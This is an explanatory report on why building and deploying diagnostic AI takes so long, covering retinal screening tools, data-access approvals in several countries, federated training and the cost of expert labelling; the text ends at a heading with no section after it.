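# Delays in Collecting Data for Diagnostic AI and Bringing It into Clinical Use

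## What steps lie between training data and a patient's diagnosis, and how long do they take?

Diagnostic AI tools are programs trained on past patient data to help detect, rule out or prioritise disease in new patients. Some mark suspicious areas on a mammogram or a chest scan. Others search hospital records for early signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Nearly every tool has one narrow task, and most advise a clinician, who makes the decision. A few, which regulators call autonomous, give a result that no clinician checks first.

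Programs that suggest diagnoses go back to the 1970s. *Meeting the Moment*, from the National Academy of Medicine, a US advisory body, recounts that experts wrote the rules of early systems such as MYCIN by hand, that doctors had to retype long lists of findings to use them, and that the systems faded from use. Current programs learn from examples. Developers collect past scans, records or signals (the training data) and attach the right answer to each one (the label), such as "cancer" or "no cancer". The program then adjusts itself until its answers come close to the labels. Testers, regulators, buyers and hospital computer departments still have work to do before it can help a patient.

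### The sequence of steps

A project starts by choosing a condition where an earlier or cheaper diagnosis would change treatment, and a moment in care when somebody could act on it. Diabetic retinopathy, the damage that diabetes does to the blood vessels at the back of the eye, fits well. It can cause blindness, doctors can treat it if they find it early, and it shows up in a photograph of the retina.

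Next the team has to obtain and label data. For *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm* (2016), Gulshan, Peng and colleagues, a group led from Google, collected 128,175 retinal photographs from EyePACS, a US source of screening images, and from three eye hospitals in India. Fifty-four ophthalmologists and senior trainees labelled the photographs between May and December 2015, and each photograph was graded three to seven times. The program is then trained on the graded photographs. It starts with random internal settings, predicts a grade for each photograph, compares the prediction with the doctors' grade and adjusts its settings slightly to reduce the error, repeating this many times across the whole collection. Computing time cannot have delayed this project for long, since the final tests began the month after the grading ended.

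Those tests were retrospective validation, in which the team ran the finished program on cases already on file. They did this in January and February 2016 with two collections not used in training, one from US screening sites and one from three French hospitals. Prospective validation is slower because testers try the tool on new patients as they arrive, sometimes in a randomised trial. They need sites, equipment, consent and enough people who turn out to have the disease.

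Once the tool has been tested, the maker applies for clearance, a regulator's permission to market it. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) grants clearance; in the European Union, the tool needs a CE mark. A cleared tool still needs a buyer, and insurers often want evidence that it improves patients' health. The National Academy of Medicine notes that makers who came through the FDA's lighter routes may not have this evidence. After purchase, a hospital or clinic installs the tool, which means connecting it to cameras or scanners and to patient records, checking that it handles data lawfully, and training staff. Deployment, the tool's routine use at that site, begins after installation, and the next site has to repeat much of the same work. Monitoring lasts as long as the tool is in use, because its accuracy can fall as patients and equipment change.

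### How testers score a tool

Every stage uses two measures: sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom a test flags, and specificity, the share of people without it whom the test clears. A tool of this kind produces a score between 0 and 1, and its developers choose the cut-off above which it raises a flag. Lowering the cut-off tends to raise sensitivity and reduce specificity. Gulshan and colleagues reported results at two cut-offs for the US photographs, 7.8% of which showed referable disease, meaning at least moderate retinopathy or signs of swelling near the centre of the retina. For 1,000 patients with one photograph each, their results would be as follows.

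| 1,000 patients, 78 with referable disease | Stricter cut-off | Looser cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90.3% | 97.5% |
| Specificity | 98.1% | 93.4% |
| With disease, flagged | 70 | 76 |
| With disease, missed | 8 | 2 |
| Without disease, flagged | 18 | 61 |
| Without disease, cleared | 904 | 861 |

The looser cut-off finds six more patients with the disease but also sends 43 more healthy people to a specialist. About 55% of the patients it flags have the disease, compared with about 80% at the stricter cut-off. The 55% figure also depends heavily on how common the disease is. If only 10 of 1,000 clinic patients had it, the looser cut-off would still flag about 65 healthy people along with about 10 true cases.

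The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises a tool's performance over all possible cut-offs. It is the chance that the tool scores a randomly chosen patient with the disease higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Gulshan and colleagues' program reached 0.991 on the US photographs.

Calibration matters for tools that predict risk as a number, as many hospital prediction tools do. If such a tool gives 100 patients a risk of 20% each, about 20 of them should turn out to have the disease. A tool can be poorly calibrated and still have a high AUROC. If a well-calibrated tool's predictions were all halved, the ranking of patients, and so the AUROC, would stay the same, but a doctor who treats everyone with a predicted risk above 10% would pass over patients whose real risk is 15%.

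### Retinal photographs, 2015 to 2026

Gulshan and colleagues published their paper online on 29 November 2016, eighteen months after the first doctors began grading. They called for research into whether the program would work in a clinic and improve care. The first US authorisation of a tool for this disease came in April 2018 and went to IDx-DR. A different team, around the ophthalmologist Michael Abràmoff at the University of Iowa, developed it, and publications on its algorithm span almost two decades.

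The trial behind it was quick by comparison. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten US primary care practices between January and July 2017. An outside firm locked the software beforehand so that the company could not change it. Clinic staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures after four hours of training, and a specialist reading centre in Wisconsin supplied the reference answers from its own, more detailed images. Among the 819 participants with complete results, sensitivity was 87.2% and specificity 90.7%, against targets of 85% and 82.5%. According to RegDataLab's *510(k) DEN180001*, a copy of the FDA's entry for the device, the agency received the request on 12 January 2018 and granted it on 11 April, 89 days later. The FDA (2018) announced the decision the same day.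 The process took about fifteen months from first participant to authorisation.

Google deployed its eye-screening system in clinics in Thailand, which had around 4.5 million people with diabetes, about 200 retinal specialists and a goal of screening 60% of those patients every year. Google held a CE mark, which covered Thailand, but in April 2020 it was still waiting for FDA approval, as MIT Technology Review reported in *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. Under the existing arrangement, nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist elsewhere, and an answer could take up to ten weeks. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes the process in more detail. Nurses emailed normal-looking photographs in batches covering several weeks of patients, and the specialist typically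 replied within one or two weeks. They sometimes sent abnormal-looking photographs by instant message and got a reply in days, occasionally in hours. The software could in principle answer in under ten minutes.

Researchers from Google visited 11 clinics over eight months, where they interviewed nurses and watched them screen patients. The software rejected more than a fifth of the photographs. Its developers had trained it on high-quality images and set it to reject any below a quality threshold, but the nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Patients whose photographs were rejected were told they had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even when the nurse saw no sign of disease. Each image also had to be uploaded to a remote server, and one clinic with a slow connection screened only ten patients in the first two hours.

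There were also benefits. Nurses could refer a patient on the spot, and some hoped the software's result would back them up with doctors who discounted their judgement. "They don't believe us," one told Beede and colleagues. Beede (2020) explains in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* that the team changed the rules during the study. Eye specialists began to review unreadable photographs together with the patient's records, so a bad photograph no longer triggered a referral by itself. The developer's own staff carried out the study through observation and interviews, and they did not measure whether anyone kept more of their sight. But the unflattering findings are believable because they are specific and a company has little reason to invent them about its own product.

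*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022), an accuracy study run alongside the fieldwork, analysed 7,651 patients screened at nine primary care sites between 12 December 2018 and 29 March 2020. Specialists re-read every image as a safeguard. For sight-threatening disease, the software's sensitivity was 91.4%, compared with 84.8% for the specialists, and specificity was nearly the same, at 95.4% and 95.5%. The software graded at least as well as the specialists it was meant to relieve, but the number of patients who got a grade that day still depended on the lighting and the internet connection. The results were published in 2022, two years after the last patient was screened.

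Use of the model has grown steadily since then but remains small compared with the need. Google announced licences for partners in India and Thailand in October 2024, in *How AI is making eyesight-saving care more accessible in resource-constrained settings*. By then the model had supported more than 600,000 screenings, and the partners still had to obtain local approvals. Hassidim and Chou (2026) report in *Google Research at The Check Up* that the total had passed one million by March 2026. Thailand's 60% goal alone implies about 2.7 million screenings a year.

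American figures are lower still. Eyes On Eyecare (2025) reported that US clinics billed the code for automated retinal analysis 3,440 times between 2021 and 2023, or 2.2% of the diabetic eye imaging in the claims data. Zhang, Jin and colleagues, in *AI Software Among Commercially Insured Populations* (2026), counted 14,133 uses of all billable AI services among 16 million privately insured adults from 2018 to 2023. Heart scans accounted for 10,575, leaving at most about 3,600 for retinal screening over the six years. Claims data miss clinics that use a tool without billing for it, and the maker of IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, reports a presence in more than 1,000 clinics, according to the 2026 review *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*. These figures are compatible if many clinics have the tool but use it on few patients.

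Places with an organised national screening programme did better. Scotland adopted automated sorting of retinal photographs in 2011, and Singapore uses a system nationally, according to Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy* (2026). England's programme photographs more than two million people a year. Researchers there compared eight CE-marked systems on about 201,000 screening visits, and the systems wrongly flagged between 4.3% and 61.4% of healthy visits. Outside Scotland, no UK or European programme had brought such tools into wide use.

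### Necessary time, avoidable delay and steps that overlap

Some of that time was necessary because a step could not have finished sooner without leaving people knowing less about the tool or exposing patients to more risk. The seven months of recruitment for IDx-DR are an example. Statisticians calculated that the trial needed at least 149 people with the disease, and it could not recruit them on demand. Partway through, the trial began to seek out patients with poorly controlled blood sugar, who were more likely to have the disease. Of the 319 recruited that way, 101 had it, compared with 97 of the other 500. At the lower rate, finding 198 cases would have taken about 1,020 participants instead of 819. Because of this targeted recruitment, the specificity figure needed a statistical correction.

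The trial also revealed a drop in sensitivity that tests on old photographs could not have shown. An almost identical version of the software had reached 97% sensitivity in the laboratory, ten points higher than in the clinics. Abràmoff and colleagues attributed the drop to a stricter reference standard, pictures taken by newly trained staff, and a less selective group of patients.

Delay is avoidable when nobody learns anything from the wait, as when a form sits in a queue, a second hospital repeats a check that the first has done, or a team discovers a problem later than it could have. The rejected photographs in Thailand seem to be an example of the last. Only 75% of the development photographs that Gulshan and colleagues' graders checked for quality were fully readable, and a few days in a dim clinic would have suggested that many photographs taken there would be unreadable too. Zhang,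 Budhdeo and colleagues (2022) argue in *Moving towards vertically integrated artificial intelligence development* that this is a general pattern. They warn that by the time a model reaches deployment, it may be too late to fix weak data connections or a lack of benefit to patients, and they recommend working on every step in parallel from the planning stage.

When steps overlap, shortening one of them may not shorten the whole process by the same amount. If a hospital needs nine months to agree a contract and four to connect the software to its scanners, the two steps take thirteen months in sequence but nine if they start together. If they start together, cutting the connection to one month saves nothing, because the contract still takes nine. Cutting the contract to two months saves five months rather than seven, because the connection still takes four. Project planners call the longest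 chain of dependent steps the critical path, and only a cut on that path brings the finish forward. A reform that shortens one step by six months may therefore shorten the whole process by six months, by less, or not at all, depending on what other work is under way at the time.

Zhang, Budhdeo and colleagues hold up the example of the Mayo Clinic, a large US hospital group, which in 2020 launched a single platform for collecting data, building models, testing them silently on live patient data and switching them on. One of its products, a program that checks ordinary electrocardiograms for signs of a weak heart, went from idea through a large randomised trial to a pilot within that setting. The case is plausible, though two of the article's authors worked for the Mayo platform and the article gives no before-and-after durations. Starting early also means that a hospital will sometimes connect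 a tool to its systems before tests show that it fails.

### The 17-year figure

Writers on medical innovation often say that research takes 17 years to reach practice. The number comes from *Managing Clinical Knowledge for Health Care Improvement* (Balas and Boren, 2000), which added up averages from separate studies. It allowed about a year and a half for journals to accept, print and index a study, about six years for the study to reach reviews and textbooks, and about nine more for a procedure to reach half the patients who ought to get it. The last estimate drew on nine established procedures, including the eye examination for people with diabetes. *The answer is 17 years, what is the question* (Morris, Wooding and Grant, 2011) compared published estimates of such lags. Researchers had chosen different start and end points, so similar totals did not measure the same thing.

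For the retinal tools, the length of the delay depends heavily on which events mark its start and end. Google's program took three years and seven months from the first graded photograph to the first patient in the Thai accuracy study. IDx-DR took fifteen months from first trial participant to authorisation, or almost two decades if the count starts with the early papers on its algorithm. Neither tool has come close to reaching half of eligible patients, the endpoint Balas and Boren used. Their 17-year figure is therefore nearly useless for forecasting how long a new tool will take to reach the market. The last nine years of their total, when the evidence is in but most patients still go without, have a much clearer parallel in the slow uptake of IDx-DR. More than three years after the FDA authorised it, 98% of diabetic eye imaging visits in US claims data involved no automated reading.

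## Why does it take so long to obtain medical data for training?

Google published its study eighteen months after doctors began grading the retinal photographs, but that period doesn't include the time it took to obtain them. Most developers have to request scans and records from hospitals, insurers and government agencies, which collected them to treat patients or pay bills. Developers need permission from several bodies, and then the holder's staff must find the files and remove patients' names.

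Published waits for medical data range from two weeks to almost three years. Most come from health research in general, and the longest was for census records as well as medical ones. The figures from before 2025 are historical, and some of the offices involved have since closed or changed their rules. But AI teams requesting patient records go through much the same steps, so the figures still help identify which steps are slow.

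### The steps of a request

Four Irish maternity units, which handle almost half of the country's births, share one electronic record system. *Accessing Anonymised Data from Ireland's Maternal and Newborn Clinical Management System* (Maher, Khashan and colleagues, 2024) describes how researchers get data from them. The researcher first asks the senior clinician in each unit to collaborate, then writes a protocol covering the research question, the methods, the patients to include and the people who will see the data. A separate sheet lists every item requested, so that the units release no more than the study needs.

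A national information governance group, which checks that the plan handles patient data lawfully and safely, reviews these papers at one of its meetings. The researcher also completes a data protection impact assessment, a form that identifies privacy risks and ways to reduce them, and applies for ethics approval. Three ethics committees cover the four units. In Cork and Kerry, the request then goes to a local governance group that meets monthly and a management committee that meets every two weeks. Once these steps are complete, data managers extract the records, irreversibly remove identifying details and send the files over an encrypted link. The process takes about six to twelve months, and longer if the request covers more units or items.

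Many holders also require a contract, usually a data sharing agreement, which sets how long the team may keep the data and who is responsible if something goes wrong. Others never release the files, such as South Korea's national health insurer, which makes researchers work in a closed office. Nam, Jo and Cho (2024), in *A population-based cohort study of longitudinal change of high-density lipoprotein cholesterol*, put the wait at about a year: two months for ethics approval, six to eight for the insurer's permission and two to three for a place in the office.

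Committees decide on ethics, governance and data access, so a request that arrives the day after a monthly meeting waits four weeks before anyone discusses it. Projects also wait for lawyers to handle contracts and for a few data managers to extract the data and remove identifying details.

### Where the months go

Committees can review applications quickly once they have the paperwork. *Research applications in the UK reviewed faster than ever in 2025* (2026), from the Health Research Authority, which runs research ethics review in the UK, gives a median time to an ethics opinion of 28 days for non-commercial studies and 29 for commercial ones. The Confidentiality Advisory Group, which reviews requests to use identifiable patient information without consent, took a median of 31 days for a full review of a research project. Overall approval in England and Wales took 70 to 73 days. These figures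 cover every kind of health research and exclude the time applicants spend preparing.

*Navigating the landscape of non-health administrative data in Scotland* (Iveson and Deary, 2019) reports how long each stage took in a Scottish project to link people surveyed as schoolchildren in 1947 to health records and the census. Preparation took much longer than the decision at three of the four approval steps. Some stages overlapped, so their times do not add up to the total.

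| Stage | Preparation | Processing |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics committee | 3.5 months | 0.5 months |
| Research network that supported the project | 3 months | 0.5 months |
| Public benefit and privacy panel | 4.5 months | 1.5 months |
| Data holders' permission | 2 months | 14 months |
| Extraction and coding | – | 10 months and unfinished |

The holder of most of the health records had only one further requirement, proof of training, but permission to use the census data took 14 months. The census holders accepted projects in batches of about five and would not take a new batch until they had cleared the last one, so forms that were ready in June 2017 were not submitted until September. In December, the government lawyer assessing them left. The lawyer's successor rejected the legal basis for sharing the data, and officials took until April 2018 to find another one in the same Act. Another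 group then asked the researchers to keep the data for two years instead of five, and permission came in August. The shorter retention period gave the people in the census some extra protection, but the wait in the queue did not.

An understaffed team then had to replace each person's identity with a random code. It finished this work for one of the two census studies in May 2019. By June, 34 months after the start, the holders were still drafting the data sharing agreements, and the researcher hired for the project had been out of post for eight months.

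A Scottish census request is close to a worst case, but a later New Zealand study also found that most of the time was spent waiting. Shahbaz, Harding and colleagues (2025), in *Time and cost of linking administrative datasets for outcomes assessment*, logged their contacts with eight government agencies while following up 859 people, all of whom had consented to the use of their records. One agency refused because it lacked the capacity. The others took between 96 and 854 days to deliver their first data. The accident insurance agency took 370 days to approve the request, then sent data four days after it received the list of participants. Over two years and four months, the researchers recorded about 25 hours of their own work on the requests, excluding weekly meetings and legal review. The pandemic and health reforms slowed the agencies, but the process was not fast even with consent from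 every participant.

Waiting times are hard to compare between countries. Edwards, Pickett and colleagues (2023) warn in *UK research data resources based on primary care electronic health records* that quoted "access times" often end when a committee approves the request, before the researcher has any data. In British Columbia, researchers can apply once to a central service that holds records from many agencies, which Ark, Kesselring and colleagues (2020) describe in *Population Data BC*. The average wait there, measured until data access, was four to six months, and it grew when a request involved more agencies or more items that needed justifying.

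Researchers can get images much sooner from an existing collection. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* drew its mammograms from OPTIMAM, an English image database built for research. Applying, getting the access committee's approval and signing the contract takes two to twelve weeks, depending on how much the applicant wants to change the standard terms.

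| Data | Place and date | Wait | Clock stops at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census and health records, newly linked | Scotland, 2016–2019 | 34 months | No data yet |
| Linked health and other public records | British Columbia, reported 2020 | 4–6 months on average | Data access |
| National insurance records | South Korea, reported 2024 | About 12 months | Place in the analysis room |
| Maternity records | Ireland, reported 2024 | 6–12 months | Data access |
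| Records from seven agencies | New Zealand, reported 2025 | 96–854 days | First data |
| Any health study | UK, 2025 | 28–29 days (median) | Ethics opinion only |
| Mammograms from a standing collection | England | 2–12 weeks | Signed agreement |

### Rare diseases, many hospitals and awkward files

If a team needs 500 cases of a disease that a typical hospital sees five times a year, one hospital would take 100 years to supply them. Twenty hospitals could supply them from five years of past records, but the team may then have to sign a contract with each hospital and wait for each one's data manager.

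A dataset drawn from several hospitals is complete only when the slowest one delivers. If each of ten hospitals independently has an 80% chance of delivering within six months, the chance that all ten do so is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%. The same effect appears with the New Zealand agencies, whose first data arrived after ten months on average but whose whole set took 28 months. A team can start training with whatever arrives first, but the tool may then do poorly on scanners at the hospitals that have not yet delivered.

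Data on rare conditions is also harder to anonymise, since a diagnosis, an age and a region may be enough to identify one person. To prevent this, data holders often block results based on very few people, and the Scottish data centre that Iveson and Deary used raised its minimum from five people to ten while they were working there. Patients are also harder to find when hospitals record the same disease in different ways. *Connecting data to accelerate research into cutting-edge treatments* (2026), an announcement from the UK's new Health Data Research Service (HDRS), describes a pilot in north London to improve how clinicians record rare diagnoses and symptoms, and another project to compare children's care across fourteen hospitals.

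File formats add work that varies by specialty. Radiology scanners share a standard called DICOM, but manufacturers can add private fields that a data manager has to check for names. Many microscope slide scanners and some eye scanners save images in the maker's own format. Somebody then has to convert the files, check that the colours and resolution have not changed, and look for identifying details in unexpected places, such as a photograph of the slide's label stored in the same file. Ordinary X-rays can have names or dates printed into the picture. An article in RAD Magazine estimated that anonymising 6,000 X-rays by hand would take 1,000 hours, or 25 working weeks, at ten minutes per image, although software can do much of the job.

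### England's COVID-19 chest imaging database

In 2020 the NHS tested how much faster it could collect data with one legal hurdle removed. That May, its AI Lab set up the National COVID-19 Chest Imaging Database to gather chest X-rays and scans for developing and checking AI tools. In 2021 Cushnan, Berka and colleagues, most of whom were involved in the project or its partner bodies, reported in *Towards nationally curated data archives for clinical radiology image analysis at scale* that the database held data on more than 15,000 patients from 22 NHS organisations.

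An emergency legal notice allowed the team to collect images without asking each patient for consent, as long as codes replaced patients' names. The notice applied in England and Wales until the end of September 2021. The team also saved time by using the Image Exchange Portal, a network that hospitals already knew how to use to send scans, so most sites needed little new equipment.

The team still obtained ethics approval, partly to reassure hospitals, and had to amend it as doctors learned more about the disease and the list of data items grew. Each hospital's data protection officer had to approve an impact assessment and a sharing agreement. The notice did not apply in Scotland, where a separate panel decided. Staff at each hospital gathered the clinical details by hand, since hospitals store test results and outcomes in less standard ways than images. The team connected the database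 to other collections one at a time. Hospitals had to exclude anyone who had opted out of research, and the database automatically deleted such records if a hospital uploaded them by mistake.

Cushnan and colleagues give no dates for the separate stages, so we don't know how many months the notice saved, but it may have been few. After the notice expired, researchers seeking the same data without consent would probably have applied to the Confidentiality Advisory Group, whose full reviews of research took a median of 31 days in 2025. The emergency probably helped more by making hospitals willing to take part and assign staff to the work. Cushnan and colleagues asked for standard agreements, automatic data transfer and money for the hospitals doing the work.

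### Why the checks exist

Patients gave these details to a doctor to be treated, and few expected a software developer to use them. Removing names does not fully protect patients. Dates, postcodes and an unusual illness can together identify a person, and software can rebuild a recognisable face from a detailed head scan. Data can also leak from well-run institutions. In 2026, news reports described data from UK Biobank, which holds the records of more than half a million volunteers, on sale online.

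Asking every patient for consent is rarely practical with past records. Some patients have died or moved, and those who reply may differ in age, health or background from those who don't, which would skew the data a tool learns from. Many countries therefore legally allow researchers to use records without individual consent under certain conditions, and a committee weighs the public benefit against the privacy risk on the patients' behalf.

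Losing public trust can delay access to data for longer than the checks do. England abandoned care.data, a plan to pool patients' records that ran from 2013 to 2016, and a later scheme to collect GP records also collapsed. *Pharmaceutical industry priorities for the Health Data Research Service*, from the drug companies' trade body, the ABPI, cites both as the starkest examples of lost trust. The drug industry wants faster access, so its agreement with privacy campaigners on this point makes the point somewhat more credible.

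The campaigners at medConfidential think the dispute is still open. Their *HDRS could be good* (2026) calls on the new national service not to process the data of anyone who has opted out of research. Their *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) accuses a flagship project that trained an AI model on patient records of claiming a success without evidence, and complains that researchers are working around patients' choices. Deleting opted-out records, as the COVID-19 database did, need not slow access much, because it takes little time once a hospital's systems do it automatically.

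### Attempts to shorten the wait

The clearest evidence for a remedy comes from the same Scottish researchers. While they waited for the census data, they ran two smaller studies using the Scottish Longitudinal Study, which holds linked records for 5.3% of the population. Its data holders had already agreed on the procedures and dealt with applicants through a single contact. Approval took under two months, and the data arrived about two weeks later. The project that was still waiting after 34 months had the same team, country and original group of schoolchildren, so the existing links and agreements probably explain most of the difference. The drawback was a much smaller sample.

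Those two studies took place in a secure research environment, where researchers work on the data without taking them away. British Columbia's version gives them remote access with two-step login. It keeps names and health details on separate servers, gives each project its own codes so that nobody can match people across projects, and logs everything a researcher exports. As of 2020, the service had recorded no breach of potentially identifying information since 1996. Secure environments make data holders more willing to agree, but they also cause delays. In Edinburgh, Iveson and Deary had to visit a monitored room, where they filled in ten forms to get their statistical software working. They also waited almost six weeks for a dataset with a missing variable restored, because the centre was short of staff. AI teams need more from these environments than most researchers do, including powerful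 graphics processors and tools for labelling images.

A 2019 Finnish law moved approvals from individual data holders to Findata, a single authority that issues permits for health and social data from many sources. According to *Standardising Access to Sensitive Data with Machine-Actionable Access Conditions* (van der Meer, Hesam and colleagues, 2026), waits for data from several sources fell from up to fourteen months to a few months on average. This compares the longest earlier waits with the average later one, so the typical reduction was smaller than these figures suggest. In the Netherlands, which has no such authority, more than a hundred national quality registries each manage their own data, and researchers apply to each holder separately.

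The European Health Data Space, an EU law adopted in 2025, extends the Finnish approach to every member state. Each country must name a body to handle requests for health data under common rules, and most of the law's research provisions apply from March 2029. Van der Meer and colleagues cite a European assessment that found that no member state was fully prepared and fewer than half had a national catalogue of their health data. Waits in countries that don't already have a central body will therefore not shorten for some years.

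The UK has moved sooner with its Health Data Research Service, a government-owned company that OECD's *UK Health Data Research Service (HDRS)* (2026) traces to a review that found access to health data slow and fragmented. The service launched in July 2026, as BioCentury's *HDRS launches as a single front door to U.K. health data* (2026) reported, and works through a network of secure environments. According to NHS England's *Health data research service*, it will provide access to diagnostic images under standard agreements and approvals, which would address the hospital-by-hospital contracts that slowed the COVID-19 database. In a December 2026 announcement, the service still described most NHS data as separately held. One of its eleven new projects will link 750,000 heart scans to patient records, and another scheme, described in South West SDE's *Funding awarded for three national health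 data transformation projects* (2026), plans to link scans and records for surgical planning. It is too early to know whether any of this has made data requests faster.

In federated training, the images stay at the hospitals. A coordinator sends the same untrained program to every hospital, and each hospital's computer trains it on local cases and returns only the adjusted settings. The coordinator averages them, usually giving more weight to hospitals with more cases, and sends the result out for another round. If a hospital with 3,000 scans moves a setting to 0.4 and one with 1,000 moves it to 0.8, the weighted average is 0.5. In a variant called swarm learning, the hospitals' computers exchange settings without a central coordinator.

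Federated training, in which the data stay at each hospital, removes the bulk transfer and may simplify the contract, but the hospitals still have to find the cases, agree on labels and approve the work. *Swarm learning with weak supervision enables automatic breast cancer detection*, which trained a program on breast MRI scans, lists separate ethics approvals for centres including Aachen, Cambridge and Zurich. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* monitored two existing chest X-ray tools in NHS hospitals. The X-rays never left the hospitals, yet the project needed approval for every site and a further one in Glasgow to link patient data. Any time saved by federated training therefore comes mainly from the steps it removes, and hospitals have to weigh that against the work of installing and maintaining a suitable computer at every site.

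## Why is labelling medical data slow?

Most medical files arrive without a label that a program can learn from. A hospital stores the scan and the doctor's written report, but seldom a plain "cancer" or "no cancer". Developers get the label from an expert who reads the image, from a laboratory test such as a biopsy, or from what later happens to the patient. An expert reading takes minutes and a biopsy result usually takes days, but a patient's outcome can take years to become clear.

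### Labels that nobody can hurry

Expert readings work well for retinal photographs because the damage is visible. For cancer, a scan is weaker evidence than a biopsy, in which a doctor removes a piece of tissue and a pathologist examines it under a microscope. But doctors only biopsy patients who have symptoms or a suspicious scan, so biopsy results leave out cancers that nobody suspected.

To find cancers that radiologists missed, a team has to wait for them to appear. Suppose a screening programme invites women every three years, and a radiologist clears a mammogram in January 2026. If the radiologist missed a cancer, the woman may notice a lump in 2027, or the next screening may find it in January 2029. Until then, nobody can safely label the 2026 mammogram "no cancer". Researchers call this wait label latency, and extra staff or faster computers cannot shorten it. Hospitals face the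 same wait after deployment, when they want to check a tool's results.

Developers can avoid the wait by using old mammograms, but then the training data are at least three years old when training starts. They can also stop following patients earlier, but if missed cancers were found at an even rate over the three years, stopping after one year would mislabel two-thirds of them as "no cancer". Even after the full three years, a radiologist has to look at the old mammogram again, because a cancer found in 2028 may not have been visible in 2026.

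### When experts disagree

Experts answer much sooner, but they often disagree. The eight ophthalmologists who graded the US test photographs for Gulshan and colleagues all agreed on 85.6% of the photographs without referable disease, but on only 19.6% of those with it. In *Variability of Grading DR Screening Images among Non-Trained Retina Specialists* (Grzybowski, Brona and colleagues, 2022), three specialists graded 670 eyes and all agreed on 385.

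Readers can disagree widely about knee X-rays. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, asked a radiologist and two trainees to grade arthritis in 50 knees on a five-step scale. Their kappa was 0.18, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. After discussion, the panel put 23 of the 50 knees in the doubtful grade between healthy and diseased. More experienced readers might have agreed more often, but many of these X-rays probably have no clear answer.

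Teams settle disagreements by majority vote, by asking a senior expert to decide, or by having the readers talk until they agree. *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) compared voting with discussion. Three retina specialists graded 1,958 photographs separately, then met to resolve every difference. Judged by the agreed answers, each specialist alone had caught between 74% and 82% of the cases of moderate or worse disease. Their majority vote caught 88%, so about one case in eight was found only through discussion. The specialists had missed tiny bulges in blood vessels or mistaken marks from a camera lens for disease.

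Discussion is slow to arrange because three busy specialists have to be free at the same time. *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography* describes a remote version in which radiologists took turns labelling an image and commenting on it, without knowing who the others were. This removed the need to schedule a meeting, but an image could need nine readings instead of the three needed for a simple vote.

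### The hours behind the retinal photographs

The expert time needed to label a dataset is the number of images times the readings per image times the minutes per reading. Gulshan and colleagues do not give the minutes, but the number of readings can be calculated. Their 54 graders read an average of 9,774 photographs each, or about 528,000 readings in total. That is 4.1 readings for each of the 128,175 photographs, which fits the stated range of three to seven. The two test collections, with seven or eight readings per photograph, added up to 92,000 more.

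Ting, Cheung and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning in estimating prevalence and systemic risk factors for diabetic retinopathy*, estimated that trained graders in one Singapore study spent two to five minutes on each photograph. The researchers assumed that graders worked five 6.5-hour days a week. The table uses the same working week to show how long the 528,000 readings would take, and adds two faster reading speeds.

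| Time per reading | Total hours | Specialist working weeks | Weeks each, if 54 graders share equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 4,400 | 135 | 2.5 |
| 1 minute | 8,800 | 271 | 5 |
| 2 minutes | 17,600 | 542 | 10 |
| 5 minutes | 44,000 | 1,354 | 25 |

Google's graders probably spent closer to one minute than two on each photograph. The busiest grader read 62,508 photographs between May and December 2015. If that grader worked 35 full weeks with no other duties, they had about 65 seconds per photograph. Grading would take longer than five seconds, since people needed roughly that long just to judge whether a photograph was clear enough to use, according to *The assessment of fundus image quality labeling reliability among graders*.

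The grading took about eight months. If the work had been split equally, at one minute per reading, each grader would have finished in five weeks. But half of the graders read 2,021 photographs or fewer each and together did at most a tenth of the work, so the pace depended on how many hours the others could spare.

Much of this effort turned out to be unnecessary, though Gulshan and colleagues could know this only after collecting all the readings. They retrained their program on smaller samples and found that its performance levelled off at about 60,000 photographs. Extra readings of the training photographs did not help either. Extra readings did help for the tuning set, a separate fifth of the photographs that the team used to choose between versions of the program. With one reading per tuning photograph instead of an average of 4.5, performance fell by 36%. One reading for each training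 photograph and 4.5 for each tuning photograph would have come to about 213,000 readings, or 40% of the actual number.

Krause and colleagues applied the lesson a year later. They trained on more than 1.6 million photographs, most of them graded during routine screening, and had specialists discuss only the 3,737 in the tuning set. Agreed answers also improved testing. When the team scored the program against them, sharper images raised its AUROC for mild or worse disease from 0.930 to 0.986, but scoring against majority-vote answers showed no clear gain.

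### Does data preparation take 70 to 80% of a project?

In *Can Artificial Intelligence Really Help?*, a guide for radiologists, Miao, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) say that collecting and curating data takes 70–80% of project time, but they give no measurement to support this. They list labelling in the next step, so labelling, training, testing and regulatory approval would have to fit into the remaining 20–30%, even though they call labelling rate-limiting.

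*A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* (Longo, Bandini and colleagues, 2026) allows 8–10 weeks to define the project, 6–8 weeks for a first model and four months to refine it. For data collection and cleaning, it gives only "High variance" instead of a duration or a fixed share of the project, and it warns that manual labelling can take several months. The phases with a stated length add up to about 33 weeks. Data work would therefore make up about 44% of the total if it took six months, 70% if it took 77 weeks and 80% if it took 132 weeks.

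In the retinal project, grading took eight of the ten calendar months from the first grade to the last test (80%), but eight of the nineteen months from the first grade to publication (42%). Both shares would be higher if they included the wait for the photographs. The 70–80% claim is therefore best treated as a rule of thumb. It may well hold for a project that starts without data, but nobody in this literature seems to have timed one from start to finish.

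### Labels taken from written reports

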